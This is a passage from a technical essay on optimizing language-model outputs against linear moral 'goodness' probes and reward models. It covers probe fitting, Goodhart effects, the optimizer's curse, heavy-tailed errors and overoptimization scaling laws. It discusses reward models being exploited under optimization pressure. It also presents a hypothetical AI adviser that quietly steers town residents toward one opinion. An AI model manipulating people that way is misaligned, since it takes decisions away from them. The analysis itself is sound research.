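Models represent which standard applies. When asked to complete "is a matter of", the 14 models chose the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five. A classifier also identified the moral phrase in 90% of pairs that matched it with a near-copy about prudence. In one pair, a driver leaves a child's seatbelt unfastened in the moral version and their own in the prudential one.

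This information affects the verdict only a little. In eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues found the direction linked to moral words by estimating at each layer which words the model was likely to produce. Removing this direction, or swapping it for another standard's, weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. These changes weakened other preferences less or not at all. The direction came from words such as "morality", not from the test pairs, so overfitting to the pairs can't explain the result. Some sets of features and neurons had moral-specific effects of similar size, but only in some models. The neurons' effect depended mostly on the situation described and was about as large when the harm fell only on the agent.

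The direction for moral subject matter was the average difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms. Adding it made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but it also lowered every kind of evaluation they gave. A developer who mistook this direction for goodness would steer the model towards disapproval.

These results come from short English phrases and fairly small models, and the instruction-tuned versions completed plain text instead of answering in a chat. Larger models might separate moral judgment more, but the results were consistent from 1 to 14 billion parameters, so the shared pathway is a reasonable starting assumption.

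### Subject matter, and directions fitted on few examples

Many published moral probes are designed to detect subject matter. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including courage and equality, on sentences relevant and irrelevant to each. The probes also detected the values in stories and in reasoning about decisions, which makes them useful for finding text about courage, for example. But relevance to a value doesn't indicate whether what a text describes is good or bad, since a story about cowardice could well be relevant to courage.

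*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fitted six similar probes, for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are the concerns that moral judgment draws on according to moral foundations theory, a theory in psychology. Each probe separated moral sentences from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. In the main model, OLMo-2 1B, the six directions had a mean cosine of about 0.26 with one another. Six non-moral probes built the same way, for properties such as tense, topic and sentiment, had a mean cosine of 0.013, so the moral directions share something that the method alone doesn't produce.

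The method can produce such a resemblance if the controls are careless. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with a single shared set of 40 neutral statements, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the mean for the moral concepts, because every direction pointed away from the same neutral sentences. The moral directions might still share only emotional charge, since moral sentences are often upsetting or uplifting. Reblitz-Richardson says a matched set of emotional but non-moral sentences would test this, but did not run that control. Because the method contrasts moral sentences with neutral ones, even a perfect result would not give a direction from bad to good.

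The small number of examples is a separate problem. Each probe had 2,049 parameters (2,048 weights and a constant) but only 32 training pairs, or 64 sentences, which leaves at least 1,984 independent ways to change the weights without altering the score of any training sentence. The probes reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy, but many quite different directions would have passed too, because a perfect result on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

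Reblitz-Richardson tested the directions' stability by refitting them on 200 resamples of the 32 pairs, drawn with replacement. From layer 6 upwards, the refitted directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original in nearly every case. However, a cosine of 0.8 is still an angle of 37 degrees, and the resamples share many of the same sentences. A harder test, in the larger OLMo-2 7B, compared directions from this dataset with directions from 30 published vignettes. The cosines ranged from only 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Reblitz-Richardson takes it as encouraging that they are all positive, and with five vignettes per foundation, some of the mismatch is surely noise. But the cosine for care was 0.19, so moving an activation 10 units along one dataset's care direction would raise the other dataset's care score by only 1.9.

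A probe's zero point also may not carry over to a new style of text. Probes for authority and loyalty, fitted on plain statements, did little better than chance at classifying narrative dilemmas. The directions still ranked moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90% of pairs, so the main problem was a shift in the scale of the scores. Best-of-n selection only needs a ranking, so it can tolerate this shift if all the candidates are in the same style. If the styles differ, a candidate may win because of its style.

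### What steering adds

Probe accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses a direction, but steering can. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues built directions for five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using breaches of social convention as a control. In base models, the directions separated Reddit posts by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. The low end of that range is weak, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.55. Steering gave clearer results, with answers to a moral questionnaire changing roughly in proportion to steering strength in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Adding just ten sparse features per foundation had a larger effect than adding the full direction in 17 of 20 comparisons.

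Steering also shifted the models' answers about political ideology, outside the questionnaire. This is consistent with the link psychologists have found between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. Optimizing a model for a score that rewards one of these concerns may therefore also shift its political opinions.

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, September 2026) provides the best evidence that a moral direction can be more than a direction for good fortune. Eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters played a person making a decision, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt also described the person's unrelated past conduct as good, neutral or bad. The researchers subtracted activations for neutral histories from those for good ones. On new cases, the resulting direction distinguished good histories from neutral ones with an AUROC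 between 0.585 and 0.936, depending on the model.

They then added or subtracted the direction while the model read a neutral history. At a common strength, the probability of the most moral choice rose by up to 17.1 percentage points and fell by up to 16.4. A comparison direction, made from histories that were favourable but not moral, had a weaker effect in 14 of 16 tests, by as much as 23.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the moral direction, because one criterion for choosing the layer was that morally irrelevant good histories should matter less. Still, the moral-specific effect is larger than the one Liga and colleagues found. This may be because the tasks differed, since this study measured choices by a character with a past, while Liga and colleagues measured verdicts on short phrases. The direction represents the virtue of a person's record, so a decent person about to do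 something terrible might score well.

The layer where a probe reads best is often not the layer where steering works best, and the two differed in seven of La Cava and Tagarelli's eight models. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, also distinguish where probes can read the ethical theory behind a reasoning step from where steering can change it. Their steering strengthened the link between consistent reasoning and accuracy in Qwen2.5-72B but erased it in Llama-3.3-70B. Developers usually choose the layer where a probe best separates the examples, as Wehner and Fritz did for toxicity, but the information read there may have little influence on what the model does.

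### Where an optimized goodness probe should break first

A probe fitted on good and bad acts will most likely fail first on texts in which things go well, or somebody acts sensibly and politely, but the act is not right. The directions for moral and other norms had cosines of 0.72 to 0.94, so moving one unit along the non-moral direction raises the moral score by that much. Most candidate replies to an ordinary request are morally similar but differ in tone, competence and how happily everything ends, so best-of-n would mainly choose between them on those differences.

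Probes fitted on other contrasts should fail in different ways. Even light selection on a probe fitted on moral against neutral sentences should favour sermons and perhaps vivid accounts of cruelty. If the positive examples contain "morally" more often than the negative ones, adding that word may be the easiest way to raise the score. A direction w fitted on a few dozen examples is most at risk from steering and from gradients passed through the probe, which can push activations along arbitrary parts of w where ordinary text rarely varies.

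Developers can look for the first of these failures before optimizing anything, by scoring cases where the wrong act turns out well or the right act turns out badly. For example, they could compare winning a raffle with a forged ticket to losing it after returning a ticket that somebody dropped. If the probe scores the forger higher, they can ask the model which act is right. If the model condemns the forgery, its concept is better than the score suggests, which points to a probe gap. But the shared direction moved the models' moral verdicts along with everything else, so in some cases the model may also judge the forgery to be right, and a more faithful probe would then give the forger the same high score.

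## Regressional failures: the shortfall to expect even from a sound probe

Suppose a developer avoids all of these problems, so that the probe reads only moral verdicts and its remaining errors are random and unrelated to how good a text is. The text with the highest score will still, on average, be less good than its score suggests. This is the regressional effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the most fundamental of the four kinds because no inexact measure can avoid it.

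### Why selection picks out lucky errors

Let P = G + e, where e is the total error (the probe gap plus the concept gap). Each quantity is measured from its average, and e is assumed to average zero at every level of G. The errors cancel out over all texts but not among the high scorers, because a text can score high through real goodness, a positive error or, most often, some of each. Selecting for high scores therefore also selects for positive errors.

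If G and e are independent and both follow bell curves, the best guess for G is a fixed fraction of the score, βP. Eric Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, finds β by working out the average of G × P in two ways. Since e is unrelated to G, this average equals the variance of G. But G averages βP at any given score, so it also equals β times the variance of P. Therefore

β = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

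Neyman's example is a government programme that runs trials of health interventions. If trial noise varies as much as the interventions' real quality, β is 0.5, and an intervention that scores 4 units above average is probably only 2 units better than average. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of real quality, β is 0.1. The percentage discount is the same for every result, so the top result loses the most units.

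If a text scores z standard deviations above average, its expected goodness is r × z standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation between P and G. This holds even if P and G are on different scales.

### Sixteen candidates and two links

Let G have variance 1. The model's concept, C, is G plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance 0.25. The probe's reading, P, is C plus another independent error of the same kind and size. C then has variance 1.25 and P has variance 1.5. The correlations are strong, at 0.89 between C and G and 0.91 between P and C.

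If we now draw 16 texts and keep the one with the highest P, its P will average about 2.16, because the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean and P has a standard deviation of 1.22. Its expected C is 2.16 × 1.25/1.5, or 1.80, and its expected G is 2.16 × 1/1.5, or 1.44. G falls short of P by 0.72, and each link accounts for 0.36 of that.

| Candidates | P of the winner | C | G |
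|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.56 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.97 | 3.31 | 2.65 |

G keeps rising and is always two thirds of P, so harder selection still finds better texts even as the shortfall grows from 0.42 to 1.32. Probes for factual matters can be useful in the same way. In Prasad and colleagues' study, success kept rising up to 256 attempts, and *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) used a probe to guide a search for correct answers.

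### Averaging over probes

Replacing the single probe with the average of ten probes for the same concept cuts the variance of the probe error from 0.25 to 0.025, if their errors are independent. The highest-scoring of 16 texts then has an expected P of 1.99, C of 1.95 and G of 1.56. The probe gap falls from 0.36 to 0.04, but the concept gap grows slightly, from 0.36 to 0.39, because selection now acts almost directly on C.

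Adding more probes would hardly help, since even a perfect readout of C would only bring G to 1.58. A developer would have to combine the concepts of several models to reduce the concept gap by averaging, but models trained on much the same text probably share many moral mistakes.

If the ten probes share labels, so that the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging lowers the error variance only to about 0.14, and the probe gap is still 0.21. All of these figures are calculated from the model, not measured on real probes. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to weaken Goodhart effects, but leave it for future work.

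### The optimizer's curse and how shrinkage corrects it

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name that seems to come from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When an analyst estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is, on average, worth less than estimated.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. Option A is the one chosen, because it has the highest estimate, and option B is the one with the highest true value. Each option's error is its estimate minus its true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so A's error is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, so A's must average zero or more. The proof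 doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors.

The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. If all the options are equally good, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options and 1.54 with ten. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three evenly spaced options. When the options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 standard deviations. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error.) When they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is only 0.07.

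Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the result, not a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the analyst shouldn't believe that estimate.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected without it:

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

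α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

The spreads are standard deviations, so with bell curves α equals β. In the example with 16 texts it is 2/3, which turns the winner's 2.16 into 1.44, its expected goodness. If the two spreads are right, this correction removes the bias, though a commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it only produces a new batch of estimates with the same problem. The revised estimates are correct on average for a given set of original estimates, which is what the analyst knows when choosing, whereas the original ones are correct on average only for options of a given true value. If the assumed spreads are wrong, some bias remains.

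Shrinking every score by the same α doesn't change the ranking, but when some scores are noisier than others, each needs an α that fits its noise, and the winner can change. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects, half of which had errors spread four times as widely as the rest. Picking the highest estimate selected one of the noisier projects 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. After the two groups were shrunk with α = 0.8 and α = 0.2, picking the highest estimate selected a better-measured project 90% of the time and was right in about 75% of cases.

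Probe scores are probably also noisier for some kinds of text than for others. Suppose α is 2/3 for ordinary prose and 0.2 for verse, which the fitting examples didn't include. Naive best-of-n would then pick a poem that scores 5 over a prose reply that scores 2.4, even though the poem's expected goodness is 1.0 and the prose reply's is 1.6.

titotal points out that α is hard to estimate in practice because nobody sees the true values. With a probe, a developer can get it more directly by asking people to rate a few hundred texts and fitting a line that predicts the ratings from the scores. The slope is α, with considered human judgment standing in for G. Random noise in the ratings makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it.

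The rated texts must resemble the candidates, though. If G has variance 1 across all texts but only 0.1 among replies to a single request, and the errors still have variance 0.5, the slope among those replies is 0.17. The highest-scoring of 16 replies would then score 1.37 above their average but be only 0.23 better. The true slope may be higher, because errors that shift all the replies' scores by the same amount don't affect the comparison.

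A fresh measurement also avoids the over-optimism. Mudd and colleagues (2025) describe the bias that arises when a company uses the same online experiment to choose a change and to estimate its effect. They correct for it with a form of shrinkage, but a developer could instead score the winner with a held-out probe, one that played no part in the selection. If its errors are independent of the first probe's, it will give the winner about 1.80 on average. That is the right value for C but still 0.36 too high for G, because a second probe for the same concept has the same concept gap. If the two probes' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out probe will give about 1.98 and reveal only half of the probe gap.

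### When a shortfall is too large

The regressional pattern does not show whether the error lies in the probe, the concept or both, and it does not mean that either one is unusually bad. With a total error variance of 0.5, G is two thirds of P however the error is divided between them. Even a sharp drop in correlation can be harmless. In the example, the correlation between P and G is 0.82 over all texts but 0.40 among the top 1% by score, simply because those texts have similar scores.

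A developer can compare the observed shortfall with a forecast. Ratings gathered with best-of-4 selection should show that G is about two thirds of P, which predicts a G of 2.65 for the best of 1,000. If people rate those winners at only 1.2 on average, over enough prompts to rule out chance, ordinary regression doesn't explain the 1.45 difference. Either the relationship between score and goodness has changed at high scores, or the errors don't fit the model's assumptions.

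The shortfall can also be suspicious under weak pressure, if it is larger than random error can explain. One could refit the probe many times on resamples of its labelled examples and see how much the scores of the same texts vary. If this variance is 0.05, but a comparison with other readouts of C puts the variance of the probe error at 0.5, most of the error is systematic, and the direction probably tracks something besides the concept. To test the concept itself, one could reword the description of an act and see how much the model's evaluation changes. If it hardly changes but people consistently disagree with it, random error doesn't explain the disagreement.

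### Errors with heavy tails

How well the forecast works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors follow a bell curve, only about one in 110 of those above 4 standard deviations is also above 5. But if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 are also above 5. This second distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential.

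Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that heavy-tailed errors can wipe out all the gain from optimization. They assume that goodness G has a finite average and is independent of the error e, and that e is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them is usually huge by itself. The tail of G must also be lighter than that of e by more than a linear factor, meaning that for some p > 1, tᵖ × Pr(G > t) / Pr(e > t) goes to zero as t grows. Under these assumptions, the average goodness of texts that score above a threshold t returns to the average of all texts as t rises.

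For example, with the 1/x³ tail and a threshold of 25, a text of average goodness needs an error above 25 to pass. A text one unit better needs an error above 24, which is only 13% more likely. At a threshold of 1,000, the advantage is 0.3%. Selection therefore hardly favours the better text. With a bell-curve error of variance 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the better text would be over 1,400 times as likely to pass.

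The rest of the proof rules out the other ways of passing. A moderately high G combined with a moderately large error is less likely than one enormous error, because it requires two unusual events. A G high enough to pass with little help from error is also much less likely, because G has the lighter tail. A very bad text would need an even larger error than an average one. Nearly all the texts that pass are therefore ordinary texts with enormous errors. "Catastrophic" here means only that the gain disappears, since with independent errors the selected texts can't be worse than average.

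Kwa and colleagues also proved that average goodness grows without limit as the threshold rises if G and e are independent, G has no upper limit, and the tail of e falls faster than any exponential. This holds whatever the shape of G's tail.

Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its output probabilities have moved. This penalty doesn't solve the problem. With the 1/x³ tail, one text in a billion has an error above 1,000. A model that produces such texts 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average score at a divergence of about 0.15. It could get the same gain at a divergence of about 0.0003 by producing texts with errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that such solutions exist, but training may not find them.

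They also tested two open reward models, which score answers in ordinary preference training. The larger model's scores on 16,000 replies from a chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. A search for high-scoring strings didn't find any extreme enough to exploit the penalty. This is mildly reassuring for goodness probes, though the study did not test any, and a stronger search might find such strings. Heavy tails are common elsewhere. In 41,000 scientific measurements, Bailey (2016) found that disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as frequent as a normal distribution implies.

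A bounded reward prevents this failure in training with a KL penalty, so converting the probe's score to a probability could help there. It wouldn't change which text best-of-n picks, because it preserves the order of the scores. Averaging ten probes with independent 1/x³ errors makes enormous errors about 100 times rarer but leaves the tail just as heavy. The median of eleven would do better, because at least six probes would have to make a huge error on the same text. Neither averaging nor taking the median would help if the heavy-tailed errors were in the concept, because C would keep rising with P while G fell back to average.

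### Errors that depend on goodness

Independence is a strong assumption, since people and models may well find some kinds of goodness harder to judge than others. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, earlier distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence and define four possible outcomes of raising the threshold.

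| Outcome | What happens among the selected texts |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | P stays correlated with G, and average G approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but average G still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Average G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average G approaches its minimum |

The example with 16 texts is benign, and it remains so if G and e are correlated but jointly normal, provided that G has the larger variance. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of e and c their covariance, then at high thresholds G averages about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) of the threshold. For a = 1 and b = 0.5, this fraction is 0.67 when c = 0, 0.63 when c = 0.2 and 0.73 when c = −0.2. Negative covariance, which means that the probe mutes real differences in goodness, therefore gives a higher average G at a given high score. But it also makes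 high scores rarer, and with 16 candidates the winner's expected G is only 1.35 when c = −0.2, compared with 1.54 when c = 0.2 and the probe exaggerates those differences.

The condition on the variances is necessary. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so higher scores go with worse texts even though everything follows a bell curve.

In their strong case, G is never below zero and the largest errors go to the worst texts. In one version, a text with G = 1 has about a 0.01% chance of an error above 10, while a text with G = 0.1 has a 41% chance. Selecting for very high scores mostly finds texts with G near zero. A goodness probe might behave like this if it occasionally gave enormous scores to eloquent defences of cruelty. Surprisingly, a lighter error tail makes G fall faster here, because the way they construct the errors then concentrates the largest ones even more in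 the worst texts.

Error that depends on goodness can do damage even without heavy tails or bias. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which G follows a bell curve with variance 1. The proxy scores texts perfectly except those within one standard deviation of average, which get a bell-curve error with mean zero and variance 4. A score above 5 is then more than 10,000 times as likely to come from a middling text with a large positive error as from a text that is that good. However high the threshold, the average goodness of the selected texts stays below 1, the top of the middling range. A developer could look for this before optimizing by checking whether the gaps between scores and ratings are wider for middling texts than for very good ones.

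Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing small reward models too hard made answers worse, which can't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues later tested seemed to be light-tailed, so they suspect that the errors aren't independent, because training for high error may favour features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

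## Extremal failures: high scores outside the range where the probe was fitted

Under regressional Goodhart, the text with the highest score is less good than it looks, but harder selection still finds better texts on average. In an extremal failure, harder selection eventually finds worse texts, because their scores lie outside the range where scores were compared with goodness and the relationship found there no longer holds. Independent heavy-tailed errors can cancel the gain from selection, but an extremal failure can leave the selected texts worse than average.

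### An over-simple fit and a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide these failures into two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the same relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the proxy's designer used too simple an approximation of it. In a change of regime, the relationship differs between regions, so even a perfect description of the ordinary region is wrong elsewhere.

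Suppose that goodness depends on a probe's score like this, with both measured from their averages:

G = P − 0.1P²

A developer who has only seen texts with scores between −1 and 1 will conclude that G roughly equals P. If the scores are spread evenly over that range, the correlation between G and P is 0.999.

| Score P | Goodness predicted by G = P | Actual G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
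| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

At a score of P, an extra unit of score adds 1 − 0.2P units of goodness. This gain is zero at P = 5 and negative above it. A text that scores 10 has only average goodness, and one that scores 12 is as bad as one that scores −2.

More ratings can reveal the curvature, but rating texts across a wider range helps much more. If each rating has a random error of 0.5, the developer would need about 1,100 rated texts between −1 and 1 for the curvature to stand out at two standard errors. With texts spread from −3 to 3, about 14 would be enough.

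If the relationship between score and goodness changes above some score, no number of ordinary texts will reveal it. Suppose G = P up to a score of 3 and G = P − 6 above it. Every rating below 3 fits a straight line, but a text that scores 3.1 has a goodness of −2.9. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. This resembles a probe that stops tracking the model's concept. In another, wind speed varies with height in a different way above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. This resembles a concept that stops tracking goodness, because a better instrument wouldn't help.

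### Why a linear score is exposed

A linear probe's score, w·h + b, has no upper limit. Fitting chooses w to separate the labelled examples and does not constrain scores far from them. In the earlier two-dimensional example, (30, 10) points the same way as (3, 1) but is ten times as long, and it scores 29 instead of 2. Most language models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer reads them, so the next layer would receive the same input in both cases despite the difference in score.

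Fitting the probe to rescaled activations prevents this, but an activation that points exactly along w then gets the highest score. Ordinary text doesn't produce such activations, because the model also has to represent the text's topic, grammar and style. If good texts typically have a cosine of 0.1 with w, an activation exactly along w has ten times their value of w·h. Steering and gradients can push activations a long way towards that point. A search over inputs can only reach activations that some string of tokens produces, but it can try many strings that nobody would write.

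A second linear probe is a poor check on such activations. If the two probes' directions have length one and their cosine is 0.8, adding 10w to the activation raises the second probe's score by 8, whatever the model's own evaluation is. A readout that depends on the later layers, such as the model's choice between two plans, is more informative.

### Searching for extreme scores

The typical extremal failure at the probe link is a string of gibberish that outscores all ordinary text. If the model's answers don't identify an act that the string describes or rank the string above a plain account of somebody's kindness, the high score isn't evidence that the model evaluates the string highly. This check has a weakness. Gibberish is as unusual an input for the rest of the model as it is for the probe, so the model's answers about it may be erratic too.

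Texts that are only slightly strange are easier to interpret. Thompson and colleagues designed their search to return a range of prompts, from fluent ones with moderate scores to less fluent ones with higher scores. A developer can read through these prompts to see roughly where high scores stop corresponding to good acts.

For very short texts, one can score every possibility instead of searching. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer (about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma).

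The highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible. One model put "LOVE" first and also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. Another model from the same developer put "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for atrocities, and the second mainly to fragments of computer code, but both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words are disproportionately common in replies that people rejected as harmful. A goodness probe could pick up the same error if the bad acts in its fitting data mention certain groups more often, and a test set from the same source would not expose it.

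Christian and colleagues also compared answers to "best thing ever" and "worst thing ever". Some tokens, including "sonder" and "depends", scored highly on both, so their scores can't have reflected goodness alone. A developer could run a similar test without human judgments of goodness by placing a high-scoring passage after "The best thing anyone did was" and then after "The worst thing anyone did was", and checking whether the probe's score changes.

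They then compared the models with visitors to EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors would therefore put a random pair in the same order about 65% of the time, and two models would do so about 78% of the time. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, and one put "Sports bra" first. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of some 7,500 items, and the models ranked it 6,591st.

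Agreement with the visitors was weaker at the extremes, at 0.19 among their top 100 items and 0.08 among their bottom 100. Part of that drop comes from the narrower range. The visitors also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, and one-word answers are unusual material for reward models trained on full replies. The study also does not separate the two links, because a reward model's score is its evaluation and there is no second quantity to compare it with.

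### Outcomes that the model rates highly and people reject

In a failure at the concept link, the text is coherent and the readouts agree. Suppose a search over descriptions of societies finds a town where nobody has quarrelled for thirty years. An AI adviser learns what each resident wants and, before any meeting, quietly steers everyone towards the same opinion. The probe gives this town its highest score, and the model also praises it and chooses it over ordinary towns. People may like it at first, but on reflection many would object that the residents no longer decide anything.

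In ordinary texts, harmony tends to go with fairness and respect, so a concept that gives harmony too much weight still works well on them. This town has harmony without the fairness and respect that usually produce it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a human parallel: our taste for sugar evolved where sugar was scarce and went with good nutrition. People with plenty of sugar eat too much of it, and a perfect readout of how much they like each food would still give sweets high scores.

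Quick ratings aren't enough to find a concept gap, because somebody who reads the town's description for ten seconds may make the same mistake as the model.

### Where goodness itself may come apart

People may also disagree about an extreme outcome after long reflection. One argument for expecting this starts with a question Gregory Lewis (2014) asks in *Why the tails come apart*, which is why the tennis players with the fastest serves are not the very best players. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. If 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three above. Around 11 of the 500 will be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but probably none of the 10 will, so the richest person most likely comes from the larger group.

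This is ordinary regression, and the most intelligent people in the example are still rich. Lewis distinguishes it from cases where too much of a good thing reverses the relationship, as when very tall basketball players lose agility.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) extends the idea to concepts. Scandinavians are the happiest people if you ask how they rate their lives, Latin Americans if you ask about positive emotions, and Africans if you ask about meaning. We learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, which don't determine which of these measures counts as happiness. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and still disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

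Nearly all moral theories also agree on easy cases, approving of giving to charity and condemning stealing from the poor. At the extreme, in Alexander's caricature, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have us sing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander doubts that "tails coming apart" is a strong enough description, because someone with a very strong grip still has a fairly strong arm, whereas each theory's ideal world is abominable to the others. A better picture of this change of regime is the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map, where several lines share a track as far as West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the region. Riding the shared track doesn't tell you which line you are on.

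If this is right, human judges will disagree about some extreme outcomes even when the probe reads the model's concept perfectly and that concept is as good as any person's. Suppose half of a panel rates an outcome 9 out of 10 and the other half rates it 1. The average is 5, the same as if everyone had found the outcome mediocre. A developer who records only averages would report a large concept gap, although half of the panel agrees with the model. The spread of the ratings and the judges' reasons are therefore worth recording.

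Unanimous rejection can also be ambiguous. Alexander's moral intuitions amount to following several moral theories at once, so every outcome beyond the point where the theories diverge seems repugnant. A panel of such judges would reject whatever extreme outcome a search produced, and no change to the model's concept would satisfy them. Alexander thinks this is a problem only for people who take morality to depend on our conception of it. A moral realist can say that one theory is right, but can't learn which one from a divided panel.

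The argument is most convincing for strong searches over plans for whole societies. The best of 16 replies to a request for advice is unlikely to be near the fork.

### Rise-and-fall curves

The best-known measurements of overoptimization concern reward models. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. They had it label pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

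They measured pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold score, R, followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula is d − 0.1d², the same curve as P − 0.1P². The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

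"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term mostly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under optimization. The paper links α to regressional failure, because the proxy reward model's own score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the difference between that slope and α is the part lost to noise.

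It is unclear how early a goodness probe's curve would peak. A linear probe has far fewer parameters than the study's smallest reward model, which had 3 million, but it reads features that a large model has already learned. As Gao and colleagues point out, the curves also leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

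Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

A divergence of K allows about as much selection as choosing among e^K candidates, and the highest of N draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 log N). But M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. In their model nothing is known about the other replies, so on average no optimizer can do better than the best of those 2M. Selection is therefore limited by the smaller of e^K and 2M.

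They tested the data half of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, although plain log M explained 99.0%. Either way, the peak gold score improves slowly with more data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

In this theory, the proxy is the best estimate the data allows, and the gain levels off under excessive optimization pressure but does not fall. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from some further defect in the proxy, such as an over-simple fit.

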